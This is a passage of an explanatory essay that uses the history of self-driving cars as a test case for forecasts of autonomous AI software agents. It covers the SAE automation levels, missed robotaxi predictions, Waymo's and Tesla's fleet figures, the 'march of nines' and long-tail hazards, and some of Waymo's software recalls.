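# Self-driving cars as a test case for predictions of rapid AI autonomy

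## What is being compared?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and from 2012 on, engineers and executives repeatedly said that cars needing no driver were only a few years away. They were wrong about the date and partly wrong about what the cars would be able to do. At the end of 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas, but only within zones their operators have mapped.

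A newer set of forecasts concerns software agents, which are AI models that work through long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Some people in the AI industry expect these agents to do whole jobs unsupervised soon. Others wonder whether agents will be delayed as self-driving cars were. To judge that, we first need to know what the cars can and cannot do. The word "self-driving" doesn't tell us much, because people apply it to very different systems.

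### Who watches the road, and who handles a failure

Engineers sort driving systems on a scale from 0 to 5, first issued in 2014 by SAE International, a standards body for the car and aerospace industries. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It is based on a list of what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers, and signaling. The list excludes choosing the destination. A system's level depends on how much of this work the machine does, who steps in when something fails, and whether the system works everywhere or only under stated conditions.

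| Level and SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Handling a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person on call in the car or elsewhere | Limited conditions |
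| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human driver could drive |

Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. Most buyers of an advanced car today get Level 2, such as General Motors' Super Cruise or Tesla's Autopilot. SAE reserves the name "driver assistance" for Level 1, but lawyers and journalists commonly use it for Level 2 as well. A Level 2 system steers and holds the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time, because the system cannot recognize some events and may give no warning when it meets one. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained this in an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). The driver must be ready to respond if another car cuts in or something falls off the truck ahead. Super Cruise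 lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but a camera follows the driver's face and the feature turns itself off if the driver stops paying attention.

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch anything. If a part breaks, the system itself must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, SAE's term for a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. In SAE's example, a car that has a failure in a city center turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. This applies only within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of area, road type, speed, weather and time in which it is meant to work.

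Level 3 falls between them. The system does all the driving, but it may call on a person to take over when it fails or reaches the edge of its ODD, and it has to keep driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. Wendling gives the example of a car that can usually pull over by itself but might break down on a bridge with no shoulder. That car is Level 3 because it cannot guarantee a safe stop every time.

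J3016 explicitly says that its levels do not rank systems by merit or sophistication, so Level 4 is not just Level 2 after more practice. Some Level 4 vehicles are very simple machines. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition for decades because no one on board has to catch their mistakes, even though a Level 2 car in freeway traffic handles far messier conditions.

An outsider can't determine a car's level by testing how well it drives. According to J3016, no complete set of tests could determine the level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on what the system was designed to do. A Level 4 system remains Level 4 even in a test car with an employee ready to grab the wheel. A person's role likewise depends on their assigned duty, not on whether they perform it. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 or 2 is still the driver, and a person on call in a Level 3 car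 keeps that duty even after falling asleep.

Two cars could drive the same route in the same way, one at Level 2 and the other at Level 4, because the levels differ in who is supposed to catch the errors. Wendling gives the example of a driverless car that comes up behind a double-parked vehicle and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line, so it signals the operations center. A passenger might not notice how the center responds, but the response determines the level. If someone there steers the car around with a joystick, that is remote driving and the system is Level 3, whereas if the person sends instructions and the car carries out the maneuver itself, that is remote assistance and the system is Level 4.

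SAE presents these roles as technical, not legal. Bryant Walker Smith (2026), a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told US senators in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that the company behind an automated vehicle should count as its driver, acting through its software and remote staff. On that view, the step from Level 2 to Level 4 moves the driver's job from the customer to the company.

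The system's skill still matters, because a sensible company will not take on that job until its system almost never needs human intervention. A Level 2 system can be very useful even if it makes mistakes that would be intolerable in an empty car, as long as its owner catches them, which owners may not always do.

The labels on the cars make this harder to follow. Tesla sells a feature called "Full Self-Driving" that still requires its user to pay attention, which makes it driver assistance. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents broad agreement among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" should describe only systems whose users need not pay attention. SAE discourages using the term at all. Some car-parts suppliers also advertise "Level 2-Plus", a label Wendling rejected: "There are no in-betweens!" Someone who counts a Tesla owner's supervised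 commute as self-driving will date the arrival of self-driving cars years earlier than someone who counts only cars that drive with nobody in the driver's seat.

### Robotaxis, safety drivers and software agents

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire with no driver. In San Francisco, for example, a customer can order a ride by phone from Waymo, a driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, and a car arrives with nobody at the wheel. Some services called robotaxis still keep an employee on board to watch the system.

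If that employee's job is to take over when the system errs, he or she is a safety driver. On a test run, for instance, a safety driver who sees that the car is not slowing for a cyclist hits the brake. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) uses the formal title "in-vehicle fallback test driver". The owner of a Level 2 car does similar work without pay.

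A software agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a company's internal systems. For example, if an online shop's checkout page stops accepting cards, the owner can ask an agent to fix it. The agent reads the code, finds the fault, changes a few lines, runs the tests and reports back. The two questions about cars also apply to agents. If a programmer reads every change before it goes live, the programmer is doing roughly what a driver does at Level 2. If the change goes straight to customers without anyone checking it, the shop is relying on the agent much as a passenger relies on a robotaxi.

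### From a good demonstration to a long wait

The comparison starts from a pattern in the history of self-driving cars. A car performs impressively in a demonstration, people who see it infer that full autonomy is close, and deployment then takes far longer than they expected.

In about 2014, a friend who worked on what is now Waymo took the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close. He later worked at OpenAI, then led Tesla's driving AI from 2017 to 2022. In June 2025 he was still warning people that self-driving was unfinished, as Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025) reports.

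A short ride can rule out a terrible self-driving system, but it can't distinguish a promising one from a finished one. A system that makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles has about a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one. If human drivers make such a mistake every 400,000 miles, a rough figure that Karpathy's interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has used, the system makes them 400 times as often.

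Karpathy compared self-driving cars with software agents in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a conversation with Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Patel began by asking why Karpathy expected a "decade of agents" when others in the industry were talking about the year of agents. Karpathy replied that the agents of the time did not work well enough because they lacked intelligence, could not use a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult, and his estimate of a decade was an intuition based on some 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

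Karpathy set a high standard for an agent, something like an employee or intern that a business might hire. Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted that he preferred a different definition and had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents. So people disagree about dates partly because they define "agent" differently, as they did with "self-driving".

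Karpathy argues from the example of self-driving cars that the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where the consequences of failure are severe. He includes serious software in that class, since one bad change to a program can expose the personal data of millions of people. Each further step in reliability, he says, takes about as much work as the one before. He also expects obstacles outside the engineering. Driverless cars raised legal and insurance questions, and people immobilized them by putting traffic cones on them. Karpathy asked what the equivalent of the cone would be for agents. He also suspects that the cars are less autonomous than they look, because remote staff help them out of sight, though he admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

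Patel offered four reasons why agents might have an easier time than self-driving cars, some of which were objections he had heard from others. First, a coding agent's mistakes may do less harm than a crash. Second, the car companies spent much of their time getting machines to perceive the world and use common sense, for example when a person waves traffic down the road, whereas today's large models already have a good deal of general knowledge. Adapting such a model to a new line of work might then be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Third, a car has to react at once, which Patel supposed keeps its models small, while an agent working on a document has time to think. Fourth, running another copy of an agent does not require another car.

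Karpathy agreed that purely digital work is vastly easier to change than anything physical, and that Patel was roughly right about response time, although serving agents to huge numbers of users would bring its own delays. He was less sure about general knowledge, because the models of 2025 still made many mistakes and he doubted that they generalize as well as Patel's argument needs. He also disagreed that self-driving had taken a decade, because he will consider it finished only when people no longer need to get a driver's license. If he is right, the time self-driving has taken so far is only a minimum to compare agents against.

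Others have made this comparison or parts of it. Karpathy had written an earlier essay on self-driving as a case study for AGI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks linked delays in driverless cars to delays in AGI in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, well before the current agents existed. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, Gary Marcus blames the cars' shortcomings on edge cases, unusual situations that confuse machine learning systems, and expects more of them in more complicated domains.

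Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They contrast driving with AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at games such as chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and data, but this took over two decades because safety concerns limited how fast developers could put more cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that booking travel or answering customers is far less consequential than driving, but they think mistakes in such work are still serious enough to make it hard for agents to learn on the job. In later work described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they suggest that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy.

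Patel called the speed of AI deployment "potentially the most important question in the world right now", and the cars are among the few cases in which anyone can watch a forecast of machine autonomy meet the world over many years. How far the case carries over to agents turns on these questions:

- Once a system handles ordinary situations well, how long do the rare ones take?
- Can a narrower task, or a person standing by, make an unreliable system useful in the meantime?
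- How much of the cars' delay came from liability, permits and public opposition, and will agents meet the same resistance?
- When an agent makes a mistake, how much damage does it do, and can anyone undo it?
- How much does it cost to put one more agent to work, compared with one more car?

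## What was predicted, and what happened?

Between 2012 and 2025, people building or funding driverless cars repeatedly predicted when the cars would arrive. The table lists twelve of the best-known forecasts and what had happened by each deadline.

| Who and when | The claim | Deadline | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would get to use self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo gave rides to selected families near Phoenix, with a safety driver on board |
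| Nissan, August 2013 | Several of its models would have commercially viable "Autonomous Drive" | 2020 | Nissan sold a hands-off highway system that the driver had to supervise |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driver's license | Late 2019 | Teenagers still needed licenses |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Tesla sold only driver assistance |
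| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car with no steering wheel would work in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Ford had no such car in service |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021 | Human drivers gave nearly all Lyft rides |
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla had not made the drive |
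| Uber, November 2017 | It would buy up to 24,000 Volvos for a self-driving fleet | 2021 | Uber had sold its self-driving unit |
| General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, November 2017 | Cruise would run a commercial driverless taxi service in big cities | 2019 | Cruise had postponed the launch |
| Waymo, March 2018 | It would add up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day | 2022 | Waymo had well under 1,000 cars |
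| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road | End of 2020 | There were none |
| Musk, July 2025 | Tesla would probably offer robotaxi rides to half the US population | End of 2025 | Tesla served Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in the car |

Read strictly, all twelve predictions were wrong. Brin's and Nissan's are the easiest to defend. Some ordinary people near Phoenix did ride in a self-driving car in 2017, if a car with a safety driver counts, and Nissan's highway system was autonomous in the loose sense that drivers could take their hands off the wheel.

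Forecasts of a first driverless service were about three years too early, and forecasts of large-scale service were much further off. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, three years after the date Brin had predicted. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, three years after the date it had predicted. The million robotaxis Musk predicted are now six years overdue, and Tesla has about 1,300.

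At least one person in the table also gave a better forecast. In March 2016 Urmson, who then ran Google's project, said at the South by Southwest festival that the wait might be three years or thirty, and that the truth was a bit of both. He expected the cars to come first to places with good weather and easy roads, which is roughly what happened.

### Waymo's 2018 plan in numbers

It is hard to measure how close most of these claims came to being true, but Waymo's is easier because it specified numbers of cars and trips. In *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018), Waymo said it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguar I-PACEs to its fleet "in the next few years", enough to drive about a million trips in a typical day. Its partner Jaguar Land Rover (2018) gave a more definite schedule, with up to 20,000 cars built in the first two years of production, but called the million trips "potential".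 Fortune (2018) reported that the cars would join the service from 2020, which puts the deadline at 2022.

In late March 2026 Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). That is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the predicted million. In November 2026 Waymo issued a safety recall for all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so four years after the deadline its fleet was 22% of the predicted size.

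The number of trips fell further short of the plan than the number of cars because the plan also assumed that each car would be very busy. A million trips a day from 20,000 cars is 50 trips per car, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with no time set aside for charging, cleaning or driving to the next customer. Dividing the daily rides of March 2026 by the November fleet gives about 16 trips per car, though the true March figure was higher because the fleet was smaller then. The planned daily total was about 14 times the March total, since the plan assumed 4.5 times as many cars as the November fleet and about 3 times as many trips per car.

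Jaguar stopped making the I-PACE in December 2024 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*), so Waymo can no longer fulfill its 2018 plan as written. It now wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The 2018 plan set the same number for the I-PACE alone, with a deadline five years earlier. If Waymo reaches its new target and each car makes 16 to 25 trips a day, the fleet will provide 320,000 to 500,000 trips a day, at most half of what Waymo described in 2018.

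### The companies that left

Four of the companies in the table have stopped developing driverless taxis themselves. In early 2018 their plans still looked promising. The Robot Report described Cruise testing hundreds of electric cars in San Francisco and Arizona for a planned launch in 2019. It also mentioned Uber's order for up to 24,000 Volvos, though it was no longer clear whether Uber would go through with the purchase.

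The doubt about Uber came from a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. In December 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, which Urmson had co-founded after leaving Google, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. Lyft sold its own unit to a Toyota subsidiary the next year for about $550 million.

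Ford had invested in Argo AI, a start-up that Volkswagen also backed. The two carmakers closed Argo in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said at the time that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off and that Ford might not need to build the technology itself.

Cruise got furthest, and by October 2023 it was carrying paying passengers in San Francisco. That month, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

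These exits make the surviving companies a misleading sample. Anyone who predicted in 2017 that driverless taxis would eventually run in San Francisco was right, but most of the firms they could have bet on are gone. Those that remain have owners who can absorb losses for a long time. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, whose "Other Bets" division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division includes other businesses, so not all of that loss is Waymo's.

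### How fast the dates receded

A list of famous forecasts is also a biased sample, because people remember the embarrassing ones. Surveys that ask many people the same questions are a better measure. In 2021 and again in 2023, the consulting firm McKinsey asked people in the industry when they expected each level of autonomy to arrive. On average, the 2023 respondents gave dates two to three years later than the 2021 respondents had. About two years had passed between the surveys, so the expected wait had not shortened. The 2023 respondents expected large-scale robotaxi service around 2030.

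The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected slower progress. On January 1, 2018, nearly three months before the Jaguar announcement, he published a list of dated predictions, which he has graded in public every January since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He expected the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, no earlier than 2022, and services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025.

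Both dates held up well. Cruise started its paid San Francisco service in 2022, at night only. Waymo reached its tenth market in February 2026, by the count in InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. But a forecast of this form is easy to get right when a technology develops slowly, since only an early arrival can prove it wrong. Brooks took a real risk in 2018, when General Motors was promising a service the following year, but his record doesn't show that he could have predicted the year of arrival.

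Brooks may also have been too pessimistic at least once. He did not expect a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points in a major city, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo's San Francisco service, which opened to everyone in June 2024, comes close to that description. Brooks has objected in his scorecards that people still help the cars remotely. In California they did so about four times per hundred rides in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data analyzed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Whether Brooks's date was wrong depends on how much remote help a car can receive and still count as driverless.

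### Why the forecasts were wrong

One explanation is that people reasoned from demonstrations, as Karpathy did after his ride around Palo Alto. After a successful demonstration, people can reasonably think the problem is nearly solved when a public service is still years away. In October 2015, a Google car with no steering wheel drove Steve Mahan, who is blind, through ordinary traffic in Austin with nobody else on board. The public could not book such a ride until five years later, and then only in part of one metropolitan area.

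Some demonstrations also made the cars look more capable than they were. In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself, with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The video showed a successful run, and viewers had no way to know how many other runs there had been. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla engineer who later led its driving software, testified in 2022 that the team had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had intervened during test runs, and that one car had hit a fence while trying to park.

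A related mistake is to treat a good driver assistance system as a nearly finished driverless one. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo has called this a "false summit". Waymo is hardly neutral, since Tesla is its main US rival and is trying to develop its driver assistance into full autonomy. Tesla has since put cars on the road with nobody in them, so this approach still looks possible, though it has taken far longer than Musk said it would.

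A different explanation is that companies seeking investment have reason to promise early dates. Musk made his forecast of a million robotaxis at an investor event on April 22, 2019, and ten days later Tesla announced a sale of shares and bonds. Waymo still makes forecasts around the times it raises money. When Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised $16 billion in February, it forecast in the same post that it would expand to over 20 additional cities in 2026. Its plan for 20,000 vehicles came out in the month that it borrowed $5 billion.

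Incentives can't fully explain the forecasts, though. General Motors spent more than $10 billion of its own money on Cruise, which would be strange if its managers did not believe in the product. Brin had no need to raise money for the project in 2012, and Google could have kept quiet. Sincere overconfidence after impressive demonstrations seems to explain the early forecasts better. It explains repeated errors less well, because a forecaster who has been misled by one good demonstration should allow more time in the next forecast. According to Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, Tesla's standard answer for a decade was that owners' cars would drive unsupervised by the end of the following year. Ten misses in the same direction look more like a habit that did the company little harm, or even helped it.

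Vague wording made some of these claims hard to prove wrong. "Up to 20,000" cars is literally true of any smaller number, including zero. In its February 2026 post, Waymo said it was "laying the groundwork" for service in the 20 additional cities, which could mean opening there or only preparing to. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous miles" on December 2, 2026, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that total included miles with a Tesla employee supervising.

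Vagueness mostly makes it easier for a company to excuse a missed prediction. It doesn't explain why the predictions missed, because Musk's very clear predictions of a self-driving trip from Los Angeles to New York and a million robotaxis also failed.

### Where the cars are in December 2026

Waymo is by far the largest US operator. It served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 13 by September 1, when it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on the same day (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month*). By October it was in 15. Its cars have driven 271.3 million miles with no one but riders on board since 2020, and averaged 3.9 million a week in the second quarter of 2026 (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). In November, California banned its cars from freeways, and within days Waymo issued two recalls (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days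 after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board to supervise. On September 3, 2026, it announced that its cars had driven a total of one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that by then Tesla ran cars without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but kept them in the Bay Area because of California's permit rules. In its best week up to late October, Tesla's cars drove 558,000 unsupervised miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring.

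Tesla's service is smaller than its number of cities suggests. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that it had 34 cars for its whole Houston zone in October. The fleet has since passed 1,300 vehicles across all cities, by Robotaxi Tracker's count, and includes the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Musk's pay package, approved by shareholders in November 2025, still has a target of a million robotaxis in operation.

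Tesla originally promised autonomy in cars that people own, but those cars still need an attentive driver. In October 2026 the company moved its date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the middle of 2027. It plans to allow this only inside the zones where its taxis already operate. A customer's car would be Level 4 in part of a city and Level 2 everywhere else, far short of the "complete autonomy" that Musk expected by 2017.

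Zoox, which Amazon owns, took the approach Ford had announced in 2016 and built a taxi with no steering wheel. It began offering the public free rides around the Las Vegas Strip in September 2025 and in parts of San Francisco two months later.

The largest services outside the United States are Chinese. Baidu's Apollo Go reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, the level Waymo had reached that April. Its smaller rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in Chinese cities, and WeRide has expanded to Abu Dhabi. Because companies in two countries with different regulators and suppliers reached a similar scale within months of each other, it is hard to attribute the arrival of robotaxis to one unusually rich or careful firm.

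### Late, then quick

Optimists can fairly reply that the technology did arrive. Someone who predicted in 2015 that San Franciscans would be able to summon an empty car by phone was right about something many people thought absurd, and being a few years off on the date matters less as time passes. Waymo has said that its first 10 million miles on public roads, mostly with safety drivers, took ten years. By the spring of 2026, its cars were driving that far every 18 days with nobody at the wheel. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the number in 2024.

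On this view, forecasts of scale may have failed because people expected steady growth from the first service to the millionth car, when there was actually little growth for a long time and then rapid growth. A forecast based only on the slow period would also have been wrong, since weekly paid rides rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026.

However, Waymo's growth has been slowing in percentage terms. Its weekly rides doubled to 100,000 in the few months up to August 2024 (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone*), while the doubling from 250,000 to 500,000 took about eleven months. In California, its largest market, rides in the third quarter of 2026 were 3% below the second quarter. July and August were weak, around the time that Waymo had paused freeway driving. Rides then reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September, 50% more than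 a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak in April.

In February, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana described a path to a million rides a week during 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In the spring, Waymo provided about 500,000 rides a week, roughly 330,000 in California and 170,000 elsewhere. If California stayed at its September level, the other states would have to provide about 640,000 a week by the end of December to reach the million, nearly four times as many as in the spring. Rides outside California have surely grown since the spring, because Waymo has opened in several more cities, but its national service took about a year and a half to grow fourfold, from 100,000 rides a week to 400,000.

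## Why did the last few percent of reliability take so long?

Karpathy calls the long stretch of work between a good demonstration and a finished product the "march of nines".

### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth. Karpathy told Patel that every nine takes the same amount of work and that a demo working 90% of the time has only the first nine. In about five years at Tesla, his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines".

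If he is right, failures fall exponentially with effort, but a car needs many nines. A car that drives 90% of its miles without a serious mistake makes one every ten miles. To match Patel's rough figure for human drivers, one mistake every 400,000 miles, it has to become 40,000 times better, which takes about 4.6 more nines. At two or three nines every five years, that is roughly 8 to 12 years.

Most of the visible improvement comes early in those years. By Karpathy's rule, each nine takes the same amount of work, but over 100,000 miles the second nine prevents 9,000 mistakes and the fifth prevents nine. A regular passenger would notice the second nine almost at once but might never notice the fifth.

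The rule is one engineer's rough impression, as Karpathy acknowledged. He didn't know whether his team had gained two nines or three, a tenfold difference in the failure rate. He also didn't say what the 90% was a percentage of. If it means 90% of ten-mile trips instead of single miles, the same calculation gives 3.6 more nines and a wait of 6 to 9 years.

A little public data supports this. Companies testing in California report disengagements, times when a test car stops driving itself and the safety driver takes over. Waymo's fell from 0.8 per 1,000 miles to 0.2 in one year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. A fourfold drop is 0.6 of a nine, so five such years would add three nines, the top of Karpathy's range. But this is one year of data from one company, and Waymo did not count every time a driver grabbed the wheel. Bosch reported 1,467 disengagements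 per 1,000 miles for 2016, but IEEE Spectrum warned against concluding that Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer, because companies count disengagements differently.

### The long tail

Karpathy's rule gives a pace but doesn't explain it. The usual explanation is the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together account for a large share of the remaining failures. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) used simple arithmetic to show why the tail is so hard to remove.

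If a car has ten faults that each cause trouble once in a million miles, it will have trouble every 100,000 miles on average. In ten million miles of testing, engineers will see each fault about ten times, and the trouble will stop once they have fixed all ten faults.

A second car might be unable to handle 1,000 kinds of hazard, each of which turns up once in 100 million miles on average. This car also has trouble about every 100,000 miles, so a passenger could not tell it from the first one. But when its engineers make it able to handle ten of these hazards, they remove only 1% of the trouble, and the car now goes about 101,000 miles between problems.

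In a bleaker example of his own, Koopman imagined a company that has tested its cars for a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and whose cars meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the company has seen each about ten times and with luck has fixed them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, it has seen only about 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. A billion miles is nearly four times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a driver.

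The tail can also produce something like the march of nines if engineers permanently fix each hazard the first time a car meets it. In the example with 1,000 hazards, the share still undiscovered after *m* miles is about e^(−*m*/100 million). Cars would therefore find 90% of the hazards in the first 230 million miles, and each further nine would take another 230 million. A small test fleet finds rare hazards very slowly. At the pace of Waymo's first ten years on public roads, about a million miles a year, a single nine would have taken 230 years. At its pace in the spring of 2026, a nine would take less than 14 months.

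Some real hazards are rarer than others, and cars tend to meet the more common ones first. The remaining hazards take longer to find, so each additional nine of reliability takes more miles than the last. By this reasoning, Karpathy's view that each nine takes the same amount of work is optimistic. But one fix may deal with many kinds of hazard, if a car that learns to avoid a mattress in the road also avoids a sofa. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because nobody can count hazards that have not yet appeared. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world. The same slides promoted a tool for finding edge cases, so he had some interest in stressing the problem, but the arithmetic is correct.

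Many of these hazards are unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop sign. If the sign's pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car trained on thousands of examples of stop signs, poles and pedestrians may still get this wrong.

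Because such combinations are practically endless, Koopman doubted early on that companies could make the cars reliable enough by test driving them and fixing each failure. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he argued that a car also needs a way to detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation, so that it can stay safe even when it doesn't know the right response. That is difficult too, because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly those situations.

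Karpathy suspects that general software engineering is harder in this respect. He told Patel that driving is one of thousands of things people do, and that software has "more surface area".

### What a growing fleet runs into

Even if a company's failure rate per mile stays constant, the public will see its cars fail far more often as they drive more miles. Suppose Waymo's cars mishandle a hazard that occurs once in two million miles. In 2016, its 60 test cars drove about 636,000 miles in California, so they would have made that mistake about once in three years. By October 2025, its cars were driving about two million miles a week and would have made it weekly. They would have made it twice a week in the spring of 2026, and the planned 20,000 cars would make it more than once a day if each drove as much as now.

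After a Waymo car went around a stopped school bus in Atlanta in 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, cited the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving as a reason to think similar incidents had probably happened already.

Patel raised the same issue about coding agents. An agent that made only one catastrophic mistake per seven years' worth of human work would make them much more often than every seven years, because it writes code constantly.

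Cars in a fleet can also fail at the same time, because a power cut or an earthquake can put every car in a city into an unusual situation within minutes. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman on what happens if 98% of the cars handle the situation correctly. In a fleet of 1,000, 20 cars would still be in trouble at once. In Waymo's present fleet, the number would be about 90 if all the cars were in the affected area.

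### School buses, floods and hand signals

Three of Waymo's recent software recalls show what happens when a large fleet encounters rare situations. A software recall is a formal safety-defect filing with NHTSA that is resolved by changing the cars' code or permitted use, so the cars usually don't go to a workshop.

| Problem | Cars recalled | Remedy | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software, November 2025 | No. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came afterwards |
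| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, April 2026 | No. Another car got stuck a month later |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software, finished November 2026 | Too early to tell |

Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop or slow down for these buses and then drive on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to its August 20 software release. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and as a result a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the school bus's way and should move. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It installed corrected software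 on every car between November 5 and 17.

Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more violations in November after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the violations continued after the formal recall in December. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that the August release may not have been the only cause.

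At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo's November update dealt with cars that moved off because they seemed to be blocking the bus, and it could not prevent a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

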